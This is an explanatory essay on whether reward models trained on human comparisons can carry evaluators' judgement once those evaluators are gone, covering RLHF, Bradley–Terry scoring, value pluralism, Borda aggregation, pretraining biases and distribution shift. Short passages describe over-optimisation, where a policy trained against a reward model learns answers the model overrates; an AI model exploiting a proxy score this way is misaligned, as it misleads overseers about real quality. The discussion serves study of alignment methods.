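# Whether learned reward models can carry human judgement after the evaluators are gone

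## How human judgements become a reward model, and how evaluators can be absent

A reward model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, usually a question and an answer to it, and returns a numerical score. The better people would judge the answer to be, the higher the score should be. Developers train reward models on human comparisons of answers and use them mostly to train chatbots and other language models, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF suits qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity.

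A reward model is trained on evaluative judgements, which are verdicts by particular people that one thing is better than another in some respect, usually for reasons. These people are the evaluators. Most of them are paid annotators, but the designers who write the annotators' instructions also count. Training produces a file of network weights that can score any text, including text the evaluators never read, long after they have moved on to other work. Whether this file can stand in for the evaluators depends on how developers make it, in what way the evaluators are absent, and what the file has to do in their place.

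### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most later work starts from this recipe. Developers take a language model that can only continue text and train it to answer questions, using roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers. Next, they collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. The InstructGPT team used 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally, they train the answering model, now called the policy, to score well on the reward model. InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts here.

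*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives an example of a choice an annotator might face. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One answer recommends a polite acknowledgement and offers a draft that apologises, mentions "unexpected challenges" and promises a new date. The other tells the student to say he was busy, since professors have to deal with it. The annotator picks the polite answer.

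Often the training data record only which answer the evaluator preferred. Anthropic's early interface offered eight grades of preference between two answers, but the team reduced these to a win or loss before training. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains shrank as training grew. The InstructGPT team collected more comparisons per prompt by having annotators rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

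To turn clicks into scores, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score r and that people tend, without being perfectly reliable, to choose the answer whose score is higher. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, so two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from an older theory of choice. Suppose a person perceives each option's score with a random error added, and picks the option that looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

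If 75 of 100 annotators prefer the polite email, A, to the curt one, B, then the gap d = r(A) − r(B) should satisfy σ(d) = 0.75. This means e^d / (1 + e^d) = 3/4, so e^d = 3 and d = ln 3, about 1.1. In practice, the network scores both answers in every pair, and training adjusts its weights to lower the average loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), rather than solving for each gap separately. On the email question, the average loss is lowest at d = ln 3. A narrower gap raises the loss on the 75 votes for A by more than it lowers the loss on the 25 votes for B, and a wider gap raises the loss on the votes for B by more than it lowers the loss on the votes for A.

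This calculation fixes the difference between the two scores but not r(A) itself. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit the votes as well as 101.1 and 100, or −5 and −6.1. Zeng and colleagues note that in general many reward functions fit the data equally well, and that a unique one emerges only if someone fixes the score of a reference answer beforehand. Since annotators compare answers to the same question, the constant added to the scores can differ from one question to the next. A high score therefore does not mean that an answer is good, and comparisons alone do not establish whether it is acceptable. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a pair may simply be the less wrong of two wrong ones.

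The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to a third answer, C. The score gaps add up to 2 ln 3, about 2.2, and σ(2.2) is about 0.9, so the model predicts that 90% would prefer A to C. That may be right, but it assumes that preferences are complete (people can rank any two options) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). A group of annotators can easily violate transitivity. If most favour A over B for politeness, B over C for brevity and C over A for honesty, no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities.

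### Training against the scores

Once the reward model exists, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats for thousands of batches or more. The quantity that training maximises is

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Developers pay that price because the score is only a proxy, and a policy that chases it too hard runs into over-optimisation: the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped.

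Human evaluators are first absent in this loop, since no person needs to read the answers. The annotators compared text from an earlier version of the model, perhaps on other prompts, and the policy's new text resembles what they saw less and less as training continues. Lambert reports that preference data works best when it comes from a closely related model, which is one reason to go back to annotators for fresh labels. The Llama 2 team collected its labels in 14 stages, and between stages the reward model alone scores the answers.

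The early experiments involved people more closely. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between short clips of play. The reward predictor learned from those choices while the agent trained. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues proposed learned reward models as a general way to align AI systems with their users. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) quotes the 2018 paper's claim that the approach is neutral between ethical outlooks, "provided we can supply enough feedback", a condition that assumes people are available to give it.

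From 2019 the technique moved from games to language models, and ChatGPT made it famous. In 2024 Lambert and colleagues, who built the Tülu 3 model, coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and no preference model is needed. AI-generated feedback has also replaced part of the annotators' work, though outsiders do not know how much of it in the latest models. Human preference is now one of several training signals, and training may run through many rounds, but it remains the main way to train for qualities that no program can check.

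### The kinds of reward model now in use

The scalar model, which gives each answer a single number, is one of several kinds of reward model in use in 2025 and 2026. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique of the answers and then a verdict. Its developers can train it on the correctness of the verdict alone or supervise the critique as well. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares these two options. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines scalar and generative scoring. With rubric-based rewards, a language model checks the answer against each item in a list of explicit criteria, and a formula combines the results into one score. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria for each, and a Gemini model as the judge, at a cost of roughly $12 for fifty steps of training. Direct preference optimisation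 (DPO), which dates from 2023, does not use a separate reward model. Developers adjust the policy directly on the preference pairs.

Researchers have not settled which kind judges best. Lambert finds that generative models tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that generative models are typically ahead in some reasoning tasks when both kinds start from the same base model. Both findings can be true, because the second mainly concerns choosing the best answer from several candidates, and Liu and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may be a poor guide to usefulness in a particular job.

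*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work arguing that ordinary preference training teaches a ranking, whereas rubric training teaches the reasons behind it. If so, this would matter when evaluators are absent, because reasons are easier to apply to new cases than a list of winners. But somebody still has to choose the criteria, and a language model judges whether an answer meets them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes strong dependence on the quality of that judging model as the drawback of the method.

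### Four degrees of absence

In the mildest case, the evaluators are *not consulted* because reading outputs is slow and expensive. This is normal while a policy trains, as in InstructGPT's final stage or the fifty steps of *Autorubric*. The evaluators could still judge the outputs if a developer showed them a sample.

At other times, asking evaluators would not help because they are *unable to judge* the work. An annotator comparing two summaries of a long novel she has not read can tell which is better written, but not which gets the plot right. Most readers have the same problem with a proof or a large program. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that would let such evaluators supervise the work anyway.

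Evaluators can also recognise a problem but have *no power to correct* it. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data in which a vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, with the first weeks used for calibration. Suppose an annotator realises in week eight that she had been rewarding flattery. She is as competent as ever, but her part in the project is over, and her labels stand unless the developer chooses to revisit them. The designers can still retrain the model, so only some of the evaluators have lost their power. But when a different team uses an off-the-shelf reward model, as Lambert says many newcomers do to avoid the cost of collecting preferences, both the original annotators and the designers may have no say in what its scores are used to train.

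Finally, the evaluators may *no longer exist*. RLHF is too young for a whole generation of annotators to have died, so this case is hypothetical. Suppose a reward model is frozen in 2026, meaning it receives no further human labels, and is still scoring outputs in 2126. Other people may be alive to overrule it or retrain it on their own verdicts. If no people are alive, nobody can object to its scores, which are the nearest thing left to a human verdict.

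These degrees of absence are not cumulative. An annotator who cannot follow a proof may still have the right to halt the project, and one whose contract has ended may still be able to follow the proof.

### What it could mean to carry a judgement

In the example of the email to the professor, suppose a different student is late with a different essay. The reward model ranks a courteous reply above a rude one, as the annotators would have done. This is *predicting familiar verdicts*, and developers measure it by holding back some labelled pairs from training and counting how many the model gets right.

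Predicting human preferences is difficult. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. All ten scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four explicit features added, including the answer's length and toxicity, the best model reached 0.84. Part of the remaining shortfall may come from disagreement among the annotators, since no model could match them all.

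Now suppose an AI agent sends the extension request to another AI agent that runs the course. No annotator compared two such messages. The annotators would probably have had a view if asked, and a reward model that matches that view is *predicting new verdicts*. The difference between its training cases and these new ones is an example of distribution shift.

The winning email attributes the delay to "unexpected challenges" that the student never mentioned, a flaw that is easy to miss. An annotator who notices it may conclude that she rewarded an invented excuse and change her verdict, but the frozen reward model will still score that email higher. To carry her judgement in the sense of *revising it as she would have*, the model would have to change its score when she would have changed her mind, and in the same direction. A model that predicts all her past verdicts correctly could still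 fail to do this.

*Keeping the authority* of a judgement is different again. A program that reproduced an examiner's marks on every script would still not be the examiner, because the university has not appointed it and a candidate who fails has no reason to treat its output as a decision. An annotator's verdict likewise had some authority because somebody had asked her for it, and perhaps also because she was one of the people who would have to live with the resulting system. Whether a score inherits any of that authority is a question of entitlement, which cannot be settled by measuring accuracy.

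### Evaluating values and inheriting them

Liu and colleagues identify three uses of reward models: guiding a finished system towards its best answers, filtering or labelling training data, and supplying the rewards in reinforcement learning. Guiding a finished system does not change its dispositions. The reward model serves as a standard for *evaluating* outputs, much as it would if an auditor used it to grade a finished system's values. In reinforcement learning, the policy's dispositions change so that it behaves in ways that score well, and to that extent it *inherits* whatever values the scores encode. Filtering has the same effect indirectly, because a policy later trains on the data that passed the filter.

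A reward model's mistakes have different consequences in auditing and training. If an auditor's reward model gives a bad answer a high grade, someone can still inspect the answer and dispute the grade. If the same faulty grades are used in training, the policy learns to give such answers, and the reward model cannot expose the problem because it grades them highly. Checking the policy then requires a standard from outside the training. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on 1,204 health prompts with machine-generated rubrics, then graded it on 500 other prompts against rubrics written by experts who had no part in the rewards. *Autorubric* used a weaker check, regrading the trained model's answers with a second language model, which may share blind spots with the first.

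DPO trains a policy on annotators' preferences without producing a separate reward model that could evaluate it. Oprea and Bâra point out that people can reuse an explicit reward model elsewhere and audit it apart from the policy. With DPO, once the annotators are gone, the only evidence of what they preferred is the policy's behaviour and the old labels, if someone kept them. Lambert and colleagues treat even an explicit reward model as a target for optimisation, not as an accurate representation of human values. On that view, it was built to pass preferences on to a policy, and its fitness as a standard of evaluation needs separate proof.

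The four degrees of absence and four senses of carrying give sixteen combinations, each with an evaluating and an inheriting version. There is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them. A reward model that agrees with people three times out of four may be good enough to compare two systems over thousands of outputs, provided its errors do not favour one system. Using the same model as a training target is riskier, because training pushes the policy towards high scores whether or not its outputs deserve them.

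The available evidence also differs. When evaluators were simply not consulted, a developer can ask a sample of them and count the model's errors. This check fails when they are unable to judge, because what the annotator says about the unread novel may differ from what she would say after reading it, and someone must decide which answer the model should predict. When the evaluators are dead, the developer can still test the model against their old labels on familiar cases, but can't ask them how they would have revised a verdict. Living evaluators can also give a model authority even if it is fairly inaccurate, as people do with a fallible deputy, and take it back if the model disappoints them. Evaluators who have died may have consented in advance, but they can no longer withdraw that consent.

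## What a human comparison records, and what the trained model contains

When evaluators leave a project, most of what remains of their judgement is a list of pairs of answers, with the preferred answer in each pair marked. The list leaves out some of their judgement. Developers make a reward model by training a language model on that list. They or another company have already trained the language model on an enormous amount of other people's text, so some of what the reward model contains did not come from the evaluators.

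### What the record leaves out

In the earlier example of the two emails to the professor, one annotator may pick the apologetic draft because it is courteous, and another because it promises a new date. The data records both choices as "A beat B". If the same annotators then compared a courteous email that names no date with a brusque one that does, they would probably disagree, but nobody could predict that from their recorded choices.

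In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preference data mix values with everything else that affects a choice. A person who puts career before relationships produces the same data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from other people. The data also omit the reasons behind disagreements. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation because open argument helps people find the truth, and another ranks them the other way because abuse drives people out of public life. If the groups discussed their reasons, they might move closer together. A table of their rankings contains only two opposite orderings, which could equally come from a difference in taste.

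Someone also has to decide which pairs to show, because the number of possible comparisons is unlimited. Edelman and colleagues point out that learning whether a person values integrity means asking about particular conflicts, such as whether to tell the truth when a kind lie is available. Whoever picks those conflicts already has some idea of what integrity is, so the designers' views affect the record before annotators make any choices.

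The record also loses the relation between ends and means. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the case of Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. She does not care about vaccination for its own sake. She wants it because she wants to avoid flu. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much a person values it, can assign a high number to being vaccinated and another to being free of flu, but it has no place for the "because". De Font-Reaulx supplies the missing link with a formula, in which the value of the vaccination is the difference it makes to Miriam's prospects:

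V(vaccinated) = [V(no flu) × P(no flu | vaccinated) + V(flu) × P(flu | vaccinated)] − [V(no flu) × P(no flu | unvaccinated) + V(flu) × P(flu | unvaccinated)]

If avoiding flu counts as 0 and catching it as −100, a vaccine that cuts the risk from 15% to 5% is worth −5 − (−15) = 10. For someone who is already immune, the risk is zero with or without the vaccine, so the vaccine is worth 0. A system that had learned only "vaccination: 10" from Miriam's choice would recommend it to the immune person too.

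Asking annotators to write down their reasons would help, and critiques and rubrics partly do this. Edelman and colleagues are sceptical of plain text too, since a written rule against slurs can lead an automated moderator to ban members of minorities who have reclaimed those slurs. They propose "thick models of value", structured representations that specify what counts as a value and how values support one another, but they say these are still mostly theoretical.

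### Preferences as proxies for values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) build a general argument from these omissions. A preference orders two options, and it is a thin concept because it contains nothing beyond "better". People usually form one through thick concepts such as honesty, humour or health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options under each concept separately, weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then decides.

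In the email example, courtesy favours the apologetic draft, while honesty may count against its invented excuse. The annotator decides that courtesy matters more here and clicks on that draft. The data record only the click. Predicting her choice in a case where honesty matters more, such as a sworn statement, would also require knowing what each value favoured and how she weighed them. On this view, preferences are therefore proxies for values, and a model that fits them is not guaranteed to extend them to new cases as the person would.

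The argument allows for reward models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that annotators usually answer a limited question, such as which response follows the instructions better, and that their clicks are evidence about a standard like helpfulness. In shopping, travel planning or mathematics homework, people are generally willing to trade one value against another, so a single score can be adequate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject treating such a score as a summary of what a person values in every situation.

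The best reply is that a reward model is a neural network, which may go through many steps to produce its single number. Some of those steps could represent courtesy, honesty and their relative weight, whereas a utility function does not represent reasons at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts. If so, the comparisons only have to identify which concepts the network already represents match the annotators' verdicts, and do not have to contain the reasons themselves. Similarly, an English speaker can work out from a few marked essays what a teacher means by "concise".

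De Font-Reaulx gives reason to think that this kind of inference can extend far. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and most people value health. Human values are connected closely enough for people to infer what others want from partial information, and de Font-Reaulx thinks machines could do the same if their models represented those connections.

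This reply shows only that a reward model could recover the reasons. Training penalises only wrong verdicts, so if the thorough answers in the training pairs are also the long ones, a network that scores length does as well as one that scores thoroughness. Whether the trained network scores length or thoroughness depends partly on the network developers started with.

### Chang's objection to non-evaluative proxies

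Ruth Chang, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, thinks the problem is more basic. The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) quotes her as saying that machine-learning algorithms are "systematically designed to achieve evaluative ends through non-evaluative criteria". Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises the argument Chang made in a February 2025 talk. She argued that designers assume they can achieve an evaluative end, such as hiring the best candidate, by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy across a wide range of circumstances. A hiring algorithm might score CVs by how closely they resemble those of current staff, which would mark down good applicants who differ from the people already hired. Chang holds that any such proxy must fail somewhere if the range of circumstances is wide enough.

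She counts RLHF among the "ad hoc guardrails" that developers add to a design that is already mistaken. More feedback would improve the guardrail without fixing the design, so she thinks current methods guarantee misalignment in the long run, however good the early results. She wants small systems that process evaluative facts directly, each built for one kind of evaluative problem.

The obvious reply is that an annotator's verdict is already evaluative. Unlike the resemblance between two CVs, "this answer is better" is a judgement of merit, and the annotator can be wrong about it by her own standards. Chang could answer that the computer receives only the fact that somebody clicked on A, which is no more evaluative than a CV. But every input to a computer is a string of symbols. If a symbol that stands for a verdict isn't evaluative, it is hard to see what input would be, and the systems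 Chang recommends would fail the same test.

Another reply starts from a view most philosophers accept, that two situations cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some descriptive respect. Two emails with the same words, sent in the same circumstances to the same effect, must be equally good. So in principle some function maps complete descriptions to correct verdicts. Chang is best understood as claiming that this function may be too complicated for any finite set of comparisons to reveal. The claim is then about how far a learned proxy stays reliable as circumstances change. The claim is quite plausible for a crude proxy like resemblance to current staff, but it needs evidence for a model trained on hundreds of thousands of verdicts, and the word "guarantees" is stronger than the argument supports.

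Chang also objects to the form of the scores, and this objection is harder to answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one would be at severe risk of poverty and a secure country with no political freedom. A person may find neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as an extra £100 a year in the democratic country, should settle the choice, but for many people it would not. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Numerical scores cannot represent this relation, because if r(A) = r(B), any increase in r(A) puts A ahead.

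The data have the same defect. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that developers generally make annotators choose and give them no way to report that two options are incomparable. It concludes that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start". Annotators may split evenly because the options are on a par, because they are equal, or because nobody knows which is better, and the fitted gap is zero in all three cases.

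This is a fault in the questionnaire and the output format, and developers could fix both. They could add a "cannot compare" button. They could also replace the single score with a range or several scores, two of the options that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list. Chang says in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) that the problem can be fixed, at some expense, by having models recognise hard choices and hand them back to people, but this solution doesn't work when nobody is available to make those choices.

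How much harm the defect does in the meantime depends on the choice. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) criticises Chang for not specifying whether she means language models that answer questions about hard choices or algorithms that make them, for example in healthcare or finance. It also disputes her view that picking arbitrarily between options on a par is never acceptable. Picking at random between two good drafts of an email seems harmless, but a system that always favoured one side of a choice between emigrating and staying would steer people on a question they had not settled.

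### Goals and errors

Even a complete record of a person's choices would not fully show what she wants, because people make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that we cannot tell from behaviour alone what a person wants and how she fails to get it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this result as a basic difficulty for learning values from choices.

The Bradley–Terry formula can illustrate it. Add a number k for how reliably a person picks the option she values more:

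P(A preferred to B) = σ(k × [r(A) − r(B)])

The person picks A 75% of the time if k = 1 and the score gap is ln 3, and also if k = −1 and the gap is −ln 3. In the first case she values the polite email more and usually chooses it, while in the second she values the rude one more but usually acts against her own preference. More clicks can't distinguish the two cases, because reversing both signs leaves every prediction unchanged. Neither explanation is simpler than the other, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations does not, in general, lead to the sensible one.

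In practice, the trouble comes from ordinary mistakes that many annotators share. Suppose 80% of annotators choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. They may value confidence, or they may value accuracy and have been fooled. In either case, the model has to score the confident answer higher to predict their choices. The standard recipe assumes that k is positive, meaning that annotators don't systematically choose what they like least, which nobody disputes. It also treats errors as random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many annotators, but a shared error becomes part of the score, and even a reward model that predicted these annotators' verdicts perfectly would reproduce it.

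Forced choices also make human comparisons harder to interpret. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* notes that a fully rational person who has to choose between options she cannot compare may seem less than fully rational. An observer trying to correct her errors might then correct a choice that was not an error.

Resolving the ambiguity requires information from outside the choices. De Font-Reaulx imagines Ben, who takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong tin. If an observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, the second explanation is much more likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend a broader assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A choice made after long thought then counts for more than a hasty one, and they suggest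 that this may be enough to avoid the problem. The assumption is reasonable, but the clicks do not establish it, and applying it requires data that preference sets often lack, such as how long each annotator took. While the annotators are still around, a developer can more easily ask them whether they noticed that the excuse in the email was invented.

### Pooling people who disagree

Developers pool the choices of many annotators, who may differ in ways that nobody recorded, though the examples so far have mostly treated annotators as one person. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2024 that ordinary preference learning on such pooled data ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point from each voter for every rival the voter places below it. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put it, this weights each annotator's choices by where the options stand in her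 own ranking.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A > B > C and the other 40% rank them B > C > A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, so A wins every majority vote it takes part in. The Borda scores, averaged over annotators, are:

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

B comes out ahead of A although most annotators prefer A to B. The reward model follows the Borda scores because of how training works. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the average loss is lowest when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A wins 0.6 of its comparisons with B and 0.6 of those with C, which makes 1.2. B wins 0.4 against A and all of its comparisons with C, which makes 1.4. These sums are the Borda scores. Solving for the Bradley–Terry scores gives about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, with the following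 predictions:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The annotators in this example are perfectly consistent, and the majority preferences do not form a cycle. The model still gets the winner of the first comparison wrong, and more data of the same kind would not change that. If C were removed from the data, the model would fit the 60–40 split exactly and score A higher than B. The order of the two leading answers depends on whether a developer happened to include a third answer that nobody puts first.

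B's victory may be acceptable. Suppose answer A contains a phrase that 40% of annotators recognise as an insult and the rest do not. B, which nobody ranks last, looks like the better answer. If the 40% only dislike A's spelling, it is less clear why they should prevail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that judgements of harm may call for giving extra weight to the people most affected, or even all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Applying any such rule requires knowing who gave which verdict. If the verdicts are pooled without that information, nobody can apply the rule, and once the annotators are gone, nobody can recover the information by asking them.

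Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the model to output a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number, so that strong disagreement shows up as a wide spread. This would warn a developer that A divides people, but it would not determine whose view should count.

### What pretraining adds

All of these gaps allow something other than the evaluators' judgement to determine the scores. In practice, much of this other influence comes from pretraining, when a language model learns to continue text, before anybody collects preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of pretraining on ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models.

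The researchers used 54 versions of a simple question, half asking for the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asking for the worst. They had each reward model score a large set of words as answers, then compared how it ranked two groups of words from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. The groups were agency words, which concern individual goals, such as freedom, success and ability, and communion words, which concern relationships, such as love, family and friendship.

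On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as it should if the rankings reflect something like a value. The difference was of medium size, at about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among their ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both families gave communion more of the top places, so the finding is about relative emphasis and does not justify describing one family as caring about freedom and the other about love.

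The difference appeared even between reward models trained on the same preference data. One developer had trained a model on each base with the same data, and the Gemma-based version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based version scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues then looked at the underlying language models, before any reward training, and found the same difference in the probabilities those models assign to the words as answers.

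They also compared the language models in a way that treats the difference between them as a reward model of its own. If reinforcement learning had turned model 1 into model 2, the reward responsible would have been, up to a constant for each question x,

r(x, y) = β × log[P₂(y | x) / P₁(y | x)]

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y, and β here is just a scaling factor. The raw ratio can be huge for junk words that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. To test this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure picked out the words they had added. Applied to the step from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, it put "Freedom" at the top of more than 85,000 entries and "Love" next to last, just above a piece of formatting.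 "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

To test how many human judgements it would take to remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the two models' scores moved closer at first, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one for words such as "families". The gap stopped closing about a third of the way through training and remained at the end. On a different dataset, they tried 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. More data narrowed the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it.

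When the researchers added a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family, its gap with Llama persisted even at 100,000 pairs, the largest amount of data, and its lean towards communion was stronger than Gemma's. They also found a striking difference between two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. That team had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings as well, so this case does not show that ordinary training on the same data would fail to remove the difference.

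The study used one-word answers to odd questions, which are very different from the essays and code that reward models usually score. Christian and colleagues point to earlier work in which longer answers showed the same pattern, but they call this evidence preliminary. They expect the leanings to affect chatbots trained on the scores, but they infer this from the top-scoring words and did not measure such chatbots. The training experiments used small models and followed only two dimensions of value. Still, the results of the comparison with identical data and settings are hard to explain without the base model's influence. Preference datasets presumably contain few pairs that bear on whether love is greater than freedom, and where the evaluators' verdicts don't settle a question, the base model's existing tendencies do.

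This also limits the reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that a language model can supply the concepts missing from the clicks. The model can supply them, but they come with weights that no annotator chose. Those weights may still be good, since pretraining text is also largely human. A developer who still has annotators can show them the cases on which a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model disagree, and retrain on their answers. Without annotators, the developer has two models trained on the same verdicts, and may not be able to tell from those verdicts alone which model is closer to the people who gave them.

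## How well reward models judge cases their evaluators never saw

Evaluators never read most of the texts that a reward model scores. Some of these texts are new because circumstances have changed, for example because users ask different questions or write in a different style. This is a passive distribution shift, because nobody selected the texts for the scores they would get. Others are new because a policy produced them while training for high scores, and the reward model is likely to rate those too highly.

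A reward model can be accurate on average and still overrate the answer it scores highest. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and the model's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors roughly cancel in the average score, but the highest-scoring answer is overrated by about 2.5 points on average. A policy trained to produce the highest-scoring answers therefore learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

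### Moving to another dataset

One way to measure passive shift is to train a reward model on one collection of preferences and test it on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* with six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For weak-to-strong training, they trained a small language model on half of a dataset's original labels, used it to label the other half, and trained a larger model on the small model's labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on original labels.

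The table gives the percentage of pairs that the Llama models ranked correctly. Guessing would score 50%. The first three rows are for models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of graded human preferences.

| Model and training labels | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, HelpSteer3 labels | 74.0 | 63.9 | 53.0 |
| Large model, small model's labels | 75.7 | 68.7 | 54.4 |
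| Large model, HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3 | 73.5 | 61.0 |
| Large model, labels from the dataset under test | 79.3 | 77.3 | 72.6 |

The large model trained on machine-made labels did little better than chance on Anthropic's pairs. The labels explain only part of this, because the model still reached only 61.0% when trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, nearly 12 points below a model trained on Anthropic's own data. The loss was almost the same in the opposite direction, from Anthropic's data to HelpSteer3. Transfers between these two datasets were harder than most. Averaged over all transfers, changing datasets lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even with original labels, and the standard form of weak-to-strong training lowered it by a further 1.15 points.

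Several things changed at once in these tests. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 56 in Anthropic's data. The labels also come from different people following different instructions or, in UltraFeedback, from GPT-4. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore not be error. If HelpSteer3's annotators like thorough answers and Anthropic's like short ones, a model that predicted the HelpSteer3 annotators perfectly would lose accuracy on Anthropic's pairs. Separating error from disagreement between annotators would require showing Anthropic's pairs to the HelpSteer3 annotators, which is possible only while they are available.

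As a remedy, Le and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving its internal activations away from those of the original language model, on the theory that preference training overwrites concepts useful elsewhere. For the Llama model trained on machine-made labels, this raised accuracy on Anthropic's pairs from 54.4% to 61.2%. For a model from the Qwen family, it lowered accuracy on the same transfer from 59.4% to 56.8%. The penalty did better than rival methods in most comparisons, but a developer without fresh labels could not tell in advance whether it would help or hurt. It also relies more heavily on pretraining, so it presumably preserves more of the value leanings acquired there.

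### Reading what the prompt asks for

Disagreement between annotators matters less if the prompt makes clear which answer is best. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark based on this principle. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, then wrote a prompt to suit each one. In a task about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A good reward model should rank the answers differently for these two requests.

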